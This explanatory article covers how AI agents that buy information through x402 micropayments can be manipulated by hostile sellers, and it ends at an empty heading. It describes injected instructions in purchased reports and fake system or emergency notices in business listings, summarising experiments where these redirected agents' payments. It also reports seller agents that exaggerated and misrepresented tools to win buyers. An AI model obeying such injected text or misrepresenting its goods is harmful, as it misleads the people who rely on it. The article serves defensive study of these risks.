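# Information bought from unknown AI agents as a channel for manipulation

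## How agents buy information and what a hostile seller can do

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps. It reads the request, calls an outside service, reads what comes back and decides what to do next. Its *context* is all the text it can draw on when it decides, including the user's request, the developer's instructions and the results of earlier steps. The model has no information about the job beyond its training and its context. *Tool output* is the text that an outside service returns, and it goes into the same context as the user's request.

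Since 2025 some of these services have charged per call, and agents have paid for them without anyone approving each purchase. A developer puts a small budget into a digital wallet, and the agent spends it as it works. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) mentions purchases of computing power, live web data, help from a more capable model, and tools that check code for security flaws. *Purchased context* is anything an agent buys from another party during a task and then reads. The seller is often a stranger to both the agent and its owner. If the seller is dishonest, its words still go directly into the text the agent reasons from.

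Suppose a manufacturer asks an agent to choose a supplier for a component. The agent has quotes from three suppliers but no figures on how often their parts fail. In an online catalogue, it finds a seller offering a failure-rate report for five cents. Neither the agent nor the manufacturer has heard of the seller. The agent buys the report, reads it and recommends a supplier. The order that depends on the report might be worth a hundred thousand dollars, which gives someone a reason to corrupt the report.

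Sales much like this one already happen. Dune, a blockchain-data company, lets agents buy queries without an account, at five cents a credit. *Paying to Know* (2026) describes a market in which shopping agents pay a fraction of a cent for a single fact about a product, such as an audited return rate. It argues that such evidence costs a lot to fake, while a star rating costs very little. But that depends on the audit, and the five-cent report has not been audited.

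### One purchase, step by step

The most widely used system for these payments is x402, a protocol (a shared set of rules for exchanging messages) that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that it has far more traffic than rivals such as the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo. The name comes from 402, "Payment Required", one of the status codes with which a web server answers a request. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, the web's engineers reserved the code in 1997. It then went unused because fixed card fees made payments under a dollar uneconomic. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites Stripe's standard US rate for online cards, 2.9% plus 30 cents; the 30 cents alone is six times the price of the failure-rate report. Buyers using x402 pay instead in a stablecoin,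 almost always USDC, which its issuer Circle pegs to the dollar. The payments go over a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, and more than half use one called Base.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, trace the sequence in detail, and Cloudflare's *x402* gives developers a shorter version. For the failure-rate report it runs like this:

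1. The agent looks through a catalogue of paid services and picks one from its *listing*, the text in which a seller describes what it offers.
2. The agent sends the seller's server an ordinary web request. The request contains the question: failure rates for this part from these three suppliers.
3. The server answers with code 402 and its terms: five cents in USDC, on Base, to a particular wallet address.
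4. The agent's wallet software signs an authorisation. It names the payer, the payee, the amount and the period of validity, and it includes a one-time number so that the ledger will accept it only once. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached. No money has moved yet.
5. The server passes the authorisation to a *facilitator*, a third party that checks it against the terms. The seller then prepares the report, and the facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the small network fee.
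6. Once the payment has settled, the server sends the report. The agent's software adds the text to the context, and the model reads it before deciding what to do next.

The signature travels in a line of the request named PAYMENT-SIGNATURE. Most research papers call this line X-PAYMENT, its name before version 2 of x402. The whole exchange takes seconds. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a similar one-cent purchase from a weather service, which needs no account and no human. Some servers release the goods as soon as the facilitator has verified the authorisation, before the money moves. Wang and colleagues consider a settled payment effectively irreversible, and x402 has no equivalent of disputing a card charge.

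Circle describes x402 as a negotiation protocol that is not itself a payment system. Every check in this sequence concerns the payment. The facilitator checks the amount, payee and signature against the terms, but nobody checks whether the report is true. *A402* (2026) points out that the facilitator does not even confirm that the seller did any work, so a seller can take the money and send nothing.

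Base warns developers that the software that lets an agent pay "automates payment negotiation, not trust". It advises them to treat whatever comes back as untrusted input and to keep the wallet's spending rules independent of any instructions in the reply. The example software also caps spending per request and per session. Such a cap would hold the manufacturer's direct loss on the report to five cents, but it would not protect the manufacturer from placing an order with the wrong supplier.

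Li et al. and Wang et al. also found ways to cheat the payment process, such as getting goods without paying. This is a separate problem from false reports, which a buyer can receive even when the payment works correctly.

### How a bought answer differs from a web page

Agents were reading web pages before they could buy anything, and hostile pages are a familiar danger. A purchase gives a hostile seller more ways to manipulate the agent than a web page does.

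The seller sees the agent's request before setting a price or committing to any content, whereas the author of a web page has to guess who will read it and why. The seller of the failure-rate report learns which part the manufacturer needs and which suppliers it is comparing, and can then decide what to charge and what to write.

The seller can also write a different answer for each buyer. Any web server can do this too, but a public page has many readers, and search engines and archives keep copies, so someone may notice if it changes from visitor to visitor. A paid report may well have only one reader, who has nothing to compare it with. The signed authorisation also contains the buyer's wallet address, and because the ledger is public, the seller can look up whom else that wallet has paid. It could then send an honest report to a wallet that looks like an inspector's and a false one to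 everyone else.

When an agent buys a five-cent report, the seller chooses every character of the reply, including anything that looks like a heading, a source note or a message from somebody else. A fraudulent review on a shopping site, by contrast, appears among other reviews on a page that the site's owner laid out.

The seller can also abandon its name. Cloudflare explains that a buyer needs only a wallet, and a seller needs little more than a web address and a wallet to receive the money. Public registries let people declare that an agent's address belongs to them, but Hodge (2026) notes in *Who's Actually Paying?* that nobody verifies these declarations and that most participants do not make them. If the manufacturer later discovers that the seller invented the failure rates, the seller can return under a new name the next day.

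### What the seller may be after

A hostile seller may want money, influence over a decision, the buyer's data, or a good reputation to use later. It can pursue most of these at more than one stage of the purchase.

| Aim | Before payment | In the delivered content | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking money | A listing that promises more than the seller will supply | Nothing of use, or a pitch for a dearer "full" report | The seller keeps the payment, since the buyer cannot reverse it |
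| Steering a decision | A listing aimed at agents that are choosing between these suppliers | False failure rates, or an order to recommend one supplier | More sales to an agent that now relies on the seller |
| Stealing data | The agent's question, which the seller reads for free | An order to send the rival quotes or a password elsewhere | The seller uses or resells what it learned |
| Gaining standing | Purchases from the seller's own wallets | Honest reports for a while, or a request for a high rating | A better rank in front of the next buyer |

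A seller who takes five cents at a time profits only by doing it to a great many agents or by getting one agent to buy repeatedly. The victims would have little recourse. Visa observes that chargeback rules assume one clear order placed at human speed. It is also unclear whether the owner, the platform, the model's maker or the merchant should be responsible if a malicious prompt redirects an agent's spending.

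Steering a decision can pay far better. One of the three suppliers could run the report service itself, or bribe whoever does, to win the whole order. The seller can steer the decision in two ways, which call for different defences. It can use *instruction injection*, which means planting an instruction in the report, such as a line telling the agent to recommend supplier B, in the hope that the model will follow it. Or it can lie about the facts, for example by writing that supplier B's parts fail half as often as they really do. A filter that looks for commands would not detect that false figure.

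A hostile seller can steal data without any trick, because the question alone reveals that the manufacturer is about to place an order. How much more the seller can steal depends on what else the agent can access and how carefully it was built. Jin and colleagues sorted 377 problem reports from software projects that connect agents to blockchains. The largest group, with 118 reports, was missing security controls, and one of those reports concerned a server that wrote its credentials into its logs.

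A hostile seller might build a reputation by delivering accurate reports for months, at a loss if necessary, so that agents choose it when a valuable order comes along. It might also buy from itself to raise its ranking. Public indexes such as x402scan rank services by completed transactions, and a seller with many wallets can complete as many as it likes.

### How much of the trade is real

That last possibility matters for judging the size of this market. People often cite the hundreds of millions of x402 payments as proof that an economy of agents has arrived. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines what the number of payments means on Base. It reports 136.7 million settlements (completed payments) from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each on average.

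Ling and colleagues had difficulty because honest agent traffic looks a lot like fraud. Agents pay around the clock, in identical tiny amounts, from wallets that a single company may have funded in bulk, all of which would look suspicious on an ordinary exchange. So the researchers relied mainly on whether the money reached anyone outside the group that sent it. They traced who had funded the wallets and where the money went after each payment, joined linked wallets into groups, and sorted the payments by what they could prove from the ledger.

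| Kind of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money never leaves a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Internal: payer and payee belong to one linked group, though some money leaves it | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Unattributed: the money reaches somebody outside the payer's group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of one another. The internal payments are harder to judge. In one group, wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which returned 98% of what it received to the wallet that had funded the payers. Ling and colleagues say that internal payments cannot count as trade between independent parties, but they make no claim about intent. They acknowledge that a company holding wallets for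 its customers could produce such payments while serving real demand.

Genuine demand is therefore between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The upper figure counts every payment that the ledger does not prove fictitious, including internal payments. The lower figure counts only unattributed money known to have reached a service in Coinbase's public catalogue. It excludes private sellers, so genuine demand is probably higher than that, but the ledger cannot narrow the range.

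Faking volume costs the faker almost nothing, because the facilitators pay the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing the entire payment count would take about $356,000 in fees, all paid by the facilitators. The largest sustained fall in daily payments began on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator started charging per payment. Some of the big groups of wallets wound down in the same weeks, so the fee may not fully explain the fall.

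The supply side is even thinner. In June 2026 Coinbase's catalogue held 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but they led to only 811 distinct payees, and two mass producers accounted for 77% of the listings. Of the 811 payees, 624 had ever received a payment, and the median among those 624 had earned $3.96 in total; 249 had earned $10 or more. Ling and colleagues also sent a single request to each of the 910 web hosts behind the listings, and 474 replied with a working demand for payment. This is a crude test, and some live services may have failed it. Even so, an agent searching that catalogue for a failure-rate report would find many duplicates and dead addresses, and few sellers with enough sales history to judge them by.

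Newer figures lead to much the same conclusion. Hodge, writing for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs in September 2026, counted 198.9 million payments totaling $52.7 million on three blockchains since May 2025. After Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.6 million remained. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from agents rather than simple scripts. Agents were moving only $5,000 to $11,000 a month. Hodge concedes that the test may undercount agents, because it classifies a wallet that keeps paying one service the same price as a script, and many real agents may behave that way.

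Others are more optimistic. Jin and colleagues saw an active market on Base, where they counted 11.6 million payments in the 30 days to early August 2026, worth $639,049 in total, or an average of 5.5 cents each. They found 84,314 sellers and only 16,892 buyers, but they did not screen out linked wallets, and the work of Ling and colleagues gives reason to doubt that there are five sellers for every buyer. The analytics firm Chainalysis put the total on Base above 138 million payments, more than 87% of them under ten cents, according to figures Grigera Naón reported in October. Its head of research expects exponential growth. That may come, but monthly volume peaked in late 2025 and had fallen by the following May, according to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*.

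None of these counts shows whether the buyer received a report or whether the report was true, because the ledger records only the payment, such as five cents going from one wallet to another. Evidence of how often a dishonest seller would succeed therefore has to come mainly from experiments.

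## Choosing a seller before seeing the goods

An agent that needs a failure-rate report has to pick a seller before it can read any of the reports. *Paying to Know* calls deciding what to buy next, and when to stop, the central open problem for such an agent. The agent should weigh the price of a purchase against the uncertainty it is likely to remove, and consult its owner when the cost of further research comes close to the value at stake. The price of a five-cent report hardly matters to the manufacturer when a hundred-thousand-dollar order depends on it, so its agent could buy one from every seller it finds. The agent would still have to decide which sellers to believe, and before it pays, it has little more than their listings to judge by.

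### Why information is hard to buy

The economist Kenneth Arrow described the basic problem in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). A buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. Unlike a car after a test drive, a failure rate cannot be returned once the buyer has seen it. This problem is known as Arrow's information paradox, or the buyer's inspection paradox.

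Arrow allowed one exception: if the seller could keep control over how people use the information, the buyer could look first and pay later. But he thought the law could only partly provide such control, because using information tends to reveal it, and because it is hard to define an item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. Buyers therefore rely on cruder measures, such as the average value of that kind of information in the past.

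*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what can happen when buyers judge goods by their average quality. Its example is second-hand cars, whose owners know much more about them than buyers do. The same model can be applied to reports. Suppose that reports cost between zero and ten cents to produce, depending on how much testing went into them, with costs spread evenly across that range. Suppose also that each report is worth 50% more to the buyer than it cost to produce. Every report is then worth selling, but buyers cannot tell a careful report from a careless one, so they offer the same price for all of them.

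At ten cents, every seller is willing to sell. The average report cost five cents to make and is worth 7.5 cents to the buyer, so no sensible buyer will pay ten. If the price drops to 7.5 cents, the sellers with the best reports leave, because those reports cost more than that to make. The remaining reports cost 3.75 cents on average and are worth about 5.6 cents. At 5.6 cents, the next-best sellers leave, and the average worth falls to about 4.2 cents. At any price *p*, the reports still on sale cost *p*/2 on average and are worth 3*p*/4 to the buyer, which is less than *p*, so the market disappears even though both sides would have gained from every sale.

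Akerlof concluded from this that the harm cheats do includes both the money they take from buyers and the honest trade that stops because buyers can no longer risk it.

Information differs from used cars in two ways that have opposite effects on whether careful sellers stay in the market. A second copy costs almost nothing, so a seller that has already done the testing may keep selling at a low price, though it has little reason to pay for more tests. A seller that wants to steer the buyer's decision may not care about the price. If supplier B is secretly paying for the report service, the service can charge five cents, one cent or nothing. Falling prices would drive out the careful testers and leave that seller in business.

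### Reading first, then buying or forgetting

Unlike a person, a program can be made to forget a report it has read, if whoever runs it deletes the text. *Conditional Recall* (2025) models this as a formal game in which a buyer who turns down an offer also loses the memory of what was in it. The seller can then show the information before a sale without letting a buyer who declines keep it.

Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, tested the idea in a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. The goods were passages from 725 research papers about language models, most of them published in 2023. The buyers had 110 questions to answer. A language model had written each question from one passage, which the researchers call the gold passage and treat as the right one to buy.

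A buyer agent posts its question and budget on a bulletin board. Seller agents search their own collections and reply with a price and the full text of anything that fits. The buyer's software removes duplicates, ranks the rest and gives the top three passages to a language model, which reads them and decides which to buy. The software immediately deletes the passages the model rejects. The buyer can ask follow-up questions based on what it has bought, and writes its final answer using only purchased passages. For comparison, Rahaman and colleagues also ran the market without inspection, so the model saw only the paper and section titles before choosing.

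Inspection led to better purchases. When the models chose between the gold passage and two other relevant ones, GPT-4 bought only the gold passage about 17% more often if it could read the texts first. The increase was about 18% for Llama 2 and less than 5% for GPT-3.5. Agents running on Llama 2 also tended to produce better answers for the same money when they could inspect, especially at higher spending. Without inspection, their answers stopped improving after about $50 of simulated spending. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 judgments it agreed with two human judges about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

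These models are now several generations old, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about today's agents. A bigger limitation is that every passage came from a real paper and none of the sellers lied. The experiment shows that reading the goods helps an agent find relevant text, but an invented failure rate can be just as relevant as a true one. An agent could read the whole report, see that it covers the right part and the right suppliers, and buy it with more confidence than the listing alone would have given.

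*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a related gap, which is that a buyer who has read the information can still misjudge its value if it lacks other facts. The paper defines this value as the improvement the information brings to the buyer's decision, minus its price. Suppose a buyer thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One piece of information raises its estimate to 40%, and a second, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. A seller who knows both does better by showing only the first, because the buyer thinks it has learned more when its estimate moves to 40% than when it moves to 20%. Similarly, a seller could truthfully report that supplier B's parts rarely failed in testing and leave out that the test lasted a week.

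The proposed remedy, the recursive inspection protocol, lets the inspecting agent return to the market before it buys the failure-rate report and invite offers of information about that report, such as a criticism of the test. Another agent can inspect those offers and invite more, up to a depth fixed in advance.

The final decision can go wrong if the agents don't pass everything they bought back up this chain. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of someone choosing between rice, raw legumes and boiled legumes. Boiled legumes are the best choice, rice is less healthy and raw legumes are toxic. One seller offers the fact that legumes are toxic, and another that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses the fact about boiling only to decide which other facts to buy, and then discards it, the person ends up eating rice. The recursive protocol avoids this by keeping everything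 the agents have bought until the final decision.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who does not yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with this protocol as with any other that relies only on purchased information. The proof assumes a reasoner who updates its beliefs perfectly and starts from the same probabilities as everyone else. They also built a working server but did not test it against dishonest sellers.

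### What a free look costs the buyer

Inspection with forgetting protects the seller from theft but creates a new risk for the buyer, whose agent has to read a stranger's text before deciding whether to deal with that stranger. In a market like the Bazaar, a hostile seller only has to make an offer that ranks among the best three for the agent to read its report, whereas in an ordinary x402 purchase it has to win the sale first.

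Deleting a passage does not undo a choice the agent made while reading it. If the passage orders the agent to buy it and reject its rivals, and the agent obeys, the software will delete the rivals' passages and keep the hostile one. If the passage only persuades the agent to reject a competitor, the rejection stands even after the software deletes the passage. Deletion may then make matters worse, because nobody can reread the text to find out why the agent made its choice.

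Recursive inspection increases both protection against manipulation and exposure to it. An honest critic can point out that the test lasted only a week, but a supplier that can pay for a false report can also pay for a favourable review of it. Every extra level also brings in text from more unknown sellers, and the agents keep whatever they buy until the end.

Someone also has to make the buyer forget. Rahaman and colleagues assume that the Bazaar controls the buyers' memory and limits how many offers each seller can send. A buyer running its own software could keep a copy of everything it saw. x402 doesn't control what the buyer remembers, so a seller there has good reason to show nothing until the buyer pays.

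### Listings designed to steer the buyer

An agent that cannot inspect the goods has to rely heavily on the listing, and small changes to the listing can have a large effect on its choice. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on how agents choose tools. In one, by Faghih and colleagues, small edits to a tool's description multiplied how often agents used it. Assertive or promotional wording can have this effect even when the competing tools do the same thing. Other researchers have designed attacks that adjust a tool's description until agents prefer it, or that flood a catalogue with entries so that agents no longer find the legitimate tools.

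*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures this kind of influence in money. If a marketing phrase makes a shopping agent as willing to buy a product at $11 as it was at $10 without the phrase, the phrase is worth a dollar to the seller. The agents responded to some phrases but not others, and their responses only partly matched those of human shoppers. The agents also strongly favoured options listed early.

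Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested what happens when a business tries to deceive. They built a simulated market in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents represent businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. The customer's assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives priced proposals and pays for one. A purchase counts as a success only if it meets every requirement, and the customer gains more if the price is lower.

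When the search system supplied the three best-matching businesses, the stronger assistants came close to the best possible result for their customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Customers' total gains also fell when the assistants received a hundred results instead of three, by 4% under GPT-4o and by 65% under Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the models contacted only a few of the businesses they found, however many there were.

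For the manipulation tests, some businesses wrote deceptive descriptions of themselves. Bansal and colleagues compared an honest description with five tactics:

| Tactic | What the business put in its description |
|---|---|
| False credentials | Awards and certificates that it did not have |
| Social proof | Invented reviews and customer numbers |
| Loss aversion | Warnings of food poisoning or wasted money at rival businesses |
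| Basic injection | Text disguised as a system instruction to choose this business |
| Strong injection | A fake emergency notice telling agents to avoid named rivals |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely responded to any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, and manipulative businesses typically averaged fewer than one payment out of a possible three. The exception was the strong injection, which raised the average to 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate. They often sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it used an injection, and the two small models also paid more to businesses with false credentials or invented reviews. A third open model, Qwen3-14B, rarely completed a payment, so its results are weak evidence of how well it resists manipulation.

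All the models, including the strongest, were biased toward the first proposal they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. In most cases, they almost never accepted the third. In the most balanced result, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to make a proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every deliberate trick, yet in some conditions it took the first proposal every time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents settled for the first acceptable offer without comparing it with others.

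If an agent asks several information services for quotes and accepts the first that looks adequate, a dishonest seller could have an advantage, since inventing a failure rate takes less time than measuring one. The manufacturer's agent could reduce that advantage by waiting for a fixed period and then comparing all the quotes.

Nobody seems to have repeated these manipulation tests on 2026 models. The gap between strong and weak models in 2025 suggests, but does not guarantee, that newer models would resist crude tricks better. It is weaker evidence about the bias toward first offers, because the strong models had that bias too. The experiment by Tang and colleagues gives a partial update, since it used buyers from 2026 but removed the attacker.

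### How honest instructions produced misleading listings

Tang and colleagues studied what happens when agents write the listings as well as read them. They used real tools from the Apify store, which sells software that collects data from websites. For each of two platforms, Amazon and Instagram, they took ten popular tools from ten different vendors. They chose thirty products or accounts on each platform and twelve facts about each, such as a product's price or an account's follower count, which made 360 questions per platform.

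Before the market opened, the researchers ran every tool on every product or account and recorded which facts it returned, so they knew which tools could answer each question. The best Amazon tool could answer 92% of the questions, while four of the ten could answer none. A buyer choosing at random on Amazon would succeed 28% of the time, and one that always chose correctly would succeed 98%. On Instagram, the figures were 35% and 94%.

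A seller agent ran each tool. It received the vendor's original listing, a description of the input the tool accepts and one real sample of its output. It could also see the rival listings and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its instructions set one objective, to be selected more often in the next round, and did not mention honesty or exaggeration. It could rewrite its listing before each of nineteen rounds, using up to 300 characters.

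The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each question, the buyer had no memory of earlier questions, saw the ten listings in random order and chose one tool. All the tools cost the same, and code names hid the vendors. Tang and colleagues repeated the market with five different seller models, using one model for all ten sellers each time.

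To measure exaggeration, they had a language model mark which of the twelve facts each listing promised. They called a promise *unsupported* if the fact was missing from the sample output the seller had seen, and *overclaimed* if the tool had returned the fact for fewer than half of the thirty products or accounts. The first is a measure of honesty and the second of accuracy, since a seller could overclaim by honest mistake if its sample was unusually complete. A second language model checked the marking and agreed on 97% of the decisions for Amazon and 99% for Instagram.

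In all twenty markets, the listings came to promise more facts than the vendors' original listings had. Tang and colleagues call this growth *toolflation*. Under every seller model, some of the new promises were for facts that the tool usually could not supply. The amount of dishonesty varied widely, as these averages over the last five rounds show. Ranges span the two buyers.

| Seller model | Unsupported promises per Amazon listing | Buyers' success on Amazon (87–89% at the start) | Buyers' success on Instagram (74–80% at the start) | Best Amazon tool's share of choices (about 63% at the start) |
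|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 91–92% | 78–92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 83–93% | 89–92% | 49% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 89–94% | 90–93% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 87–90% | 75% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 29–31% | 40% | 11% |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, the buyers' success fell from as much as 89% to about 30% on Amazon, and from an average of 77% to 40% on Instagram. With the other four models, the buyers' success never ended more than seven points below where it began, and it rose in eleven of sixteen markets. Moderate self-promotion helped the buyers, because a list of specific facts gives them more information than a vague description. The best tool still often lost customers under these four models, but those customers went to other tools that could do the job.

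The Gemini sellers exaggerated and also copied the listings that buyers chose most often, until the listings were very similar. In one round, six of the ten Amazon tools opened with the same sentence. With almost nothing to distinguish the tools, the buyers chose the first one listed for 61% to 79% of the questions. Since the order was random, this was close to choosing at random. In the other markets, where the listings still differed, these 2026 models mostly ignored position, choosing the first tool 8% to 25% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

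One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details, which could not answer any of the questions. At first its Gemini seller described it accurately, and no buyer chose it. By the fourth round, the seller was copying the wording of its successful rivals and presenting the database as a tool for collecting product data. Buyers later chose it up to 53 times in a round. The seller twice returned to an accurate description, and both times sales stopped until it copied its rivals again.

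Adding one sentence to the seller's instructions prevented most of this. In a shorter run on Amazon with Claude Code as the buyer, Tang and colleagues told the Gemini sellers to describe only what their tools actually return. The buyers' success rate was 94%, compared with 41% under the original instructions over the same rounds. It was 30% when the researchers instead told the sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected. GPT-5.6 Sol sellers stayed restrained under all three instructions. But the vendor writes these instructions, and a vendor who profits from exaggeration has no reason to add the sentence. Tang and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yang and others in which seller agents invented product features even after the researchers had told them to be honest.

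Some features of the experiment probably made the damage worse than it would be in a real market. The buyers could not remember that a tool had failed them, and they had no prices, vendor names or usage figures to help them choose. All ten sellers also ran on the same model, which may have made copying more uniform. But the experiment was easier on buyers than buying a failure-rate report would be, because they could see when a tool had not returned a product's price and try another, while a buyer given a false failure rate would see no sign that the purchase had failed.

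Tang and colleagues explain the collapse with the economic theory of *cheap talk*, meaning statements that a speaker can make freely and the listener cannot check. When every seller wants the sale regardless of what it is selling, good and bad sellers have the same reason to make any promise that attracts buyers, so buyers can't use those promises to tell them apart. They recommend that marketplaces publish records of what each tool has actually returned. Such records would have exposed the contact database immediately. They would be less effective against an invented failure rate, because the marketplace can see that the seller returned a number but not whether it is true.

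The researchers hid vendor names and usage counts because buyers might otherwise have chosen by reputation. Many real marketplaces show ratings or sales figures beside each listing, and sellers can manipulate those too.

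## How fake identities corrupt agent ratings

Suppose the seller of the five-cent report has an average rating of 90 out of 100 from forty reviews. The manufacturer's agent has never dealt with this seller, so these reviews may be the best evidence it can find, but they are useful only if different customers wrote them. One person with forty wallets could have written them all, or the seller could have added twenty fake reviews to twenty honest ones.

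Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*: one party poses as many independent identities to gain influence.

### Why strangers cannot show that they are different people

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) introduced the term in a discussion of peer-to-peer systems, in which ordinary computers serve one another without a central operator. Such systems often stored a file on several machines so that no single bad machine could lose it. That precaution fails if one machine is posing as several under different names. Averaging ratings from many reviewers depends on the same kind of redundancy.

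Douceur distinguishes an *entity*, the party that exists, from an *identity*, the name it presents. A computer that communicates with unknown parties only over a network sees only their identities. It has three ways to find out whether two identities belong to different entities: it can ask a trusted authority, test them itself, or rely on other participants' reports.

A test is useful only if it demands more than a single entity could do alone. The computer might set each identity a puzzle that takes a minute of processing, give it a large unique file to store, or accept only replies that arrive within a short interval. An attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest honest participant can still pass as a hundred participants. The computer also has to test everyone at once. If it sets the puzzles one after another, the attacker can solve them all on one machine and present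 as many identities as it likes.

Relying on other participants has similar problems. If a newcomer needs ten existing members to vouch for it, an attacker that controls ten members can admit any number of fakes. If honest members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can get several identities accepted by showing a different one to each group of ten. With a thousand honest members, it can get a hundred identities accepted.

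Douceur's assumptions favor the defender. In his model, every message reaches everyone, honest participants follow the rules exactly, and nobody can break the cryptography that ties an identity to its key. The attacker still succeeds, because stopping the attacker would require all participants to have nearly equal resources and to test every identity at the same moment. The number of participants who must vouch for a newcomer would also have to exceed the number of bad participants. Douceur thought no large system could meet these conditions.

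The argument does not apply where an authority hands out identities, even if nobody thinks of it as an authority. For example, a system that recognises machines by their internet addresses relies on the bodies that allocate those addresses. The argument also allows for fake identities that cost money. If the attacker cannot recover that money, they can afford only so many identities. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open environments" for public infrastructure where agents operate without a central governing authority. In these environments, price may be the only limit on the number of fake identities.

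### What ERC-8004 records and who may rate

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public blockchain registries of AI agents. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on two others, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 173,473 agents and about 155,300 ratings across all entries on the three chains up to 13 May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 registered identities by October.

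An identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service.

A separate reputation registry holds the ratings. Each rating contains the agent's number, the reviewer's wallet address, a score, and up to two tags that name what the score measures, such as "uptime". The reviewer can add a link to an outside file with more detail, such as proof of payment. Reviewers can withdraw a rating, but it stays on the ledger, marked as withdrawn. Anyone can reply to a rating. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it.

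Anyone with a wallet can rate an agent without registering, leaving a deposit or buying anything. The registry's software bars only the agent's owner and any operator the owner has authorised from rating it. The blockchain-services firm QuickNode (2026) explains that the software takes the reviewer's address from the transaction itself, so nobody can post a rating from a wallet they don't control. But the owner of a failure-rate service can open a second wallet, send it a few cents for the network fee and give the service a score of 100.

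Earlier drafts were stricter. In the first, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a seller that accepted a task also authorised the customer to leave feedback. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, kept this rule and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The launched contract, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, has neither rule. Authorisation would have protected honest sellers from false complaints by strangers, but a dishonest seller could have authorised its own wallets and refused unhappy customers. Ethereum's *ERC 8004* acknowledged that Sybil attacks would still be possible.

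### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that a score must meet if buyers are to rely on it when some reviewers are dishonest:

- The ratings behind it measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few false ratings cannot move it to wherever the manipulator wants.
- Each rating reflects a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
- Manipulating it costs more than the manipulator can gain.

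They applied these to the plain average of an agent's ratings, which failed all four.

The scales differ because the designers deliberately left scores and tags open, so that developers could record anything from response times to revenue. On Base, 764 ratings are above 100, and 730 of those are revenue figures. Scales can differ even under one tag. Of the 19 ratings on Ethereum tagged "review", some appear to be out of 5 and others out of 100. A customer who gives 4 out of 5 and one who gives 86 out of 100 are both fairly satisfied, but the average of their scores is 45. Xiong and colleagues also compared the scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and found almost no relationship between the two (a rank correlation of 0.05). A buyer couldn't tell from the averages that reviewers on the two chains may have been measuring different things.

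Very few reviewers offer evidence that they bought anything. On each chain, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings cite neither a payment nor a task. Since reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, Xiong and colleagues also searched the ledger. During the study period, 93.8% of reviewers on Base sent no USDC payments of the type x402 uses. Some may have used a free service or paid from another wallet, but nothing on the ledger supports their ratings.

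A rating costs only the network fee, which had a median of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Xiong and colleagues used an agent's past income to estimate what a manipulator might gain. Among agents on Base whose income they could identify, the median was about 70 cents, or 259 times the cost of a rating. Past income is a rough guide to the potential gain, and probably far too low for the failure-rate service. If one of the suppliers secretly controls that service, the gain is a hundred-thousand-dollar order.

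### How many false ratings it takes

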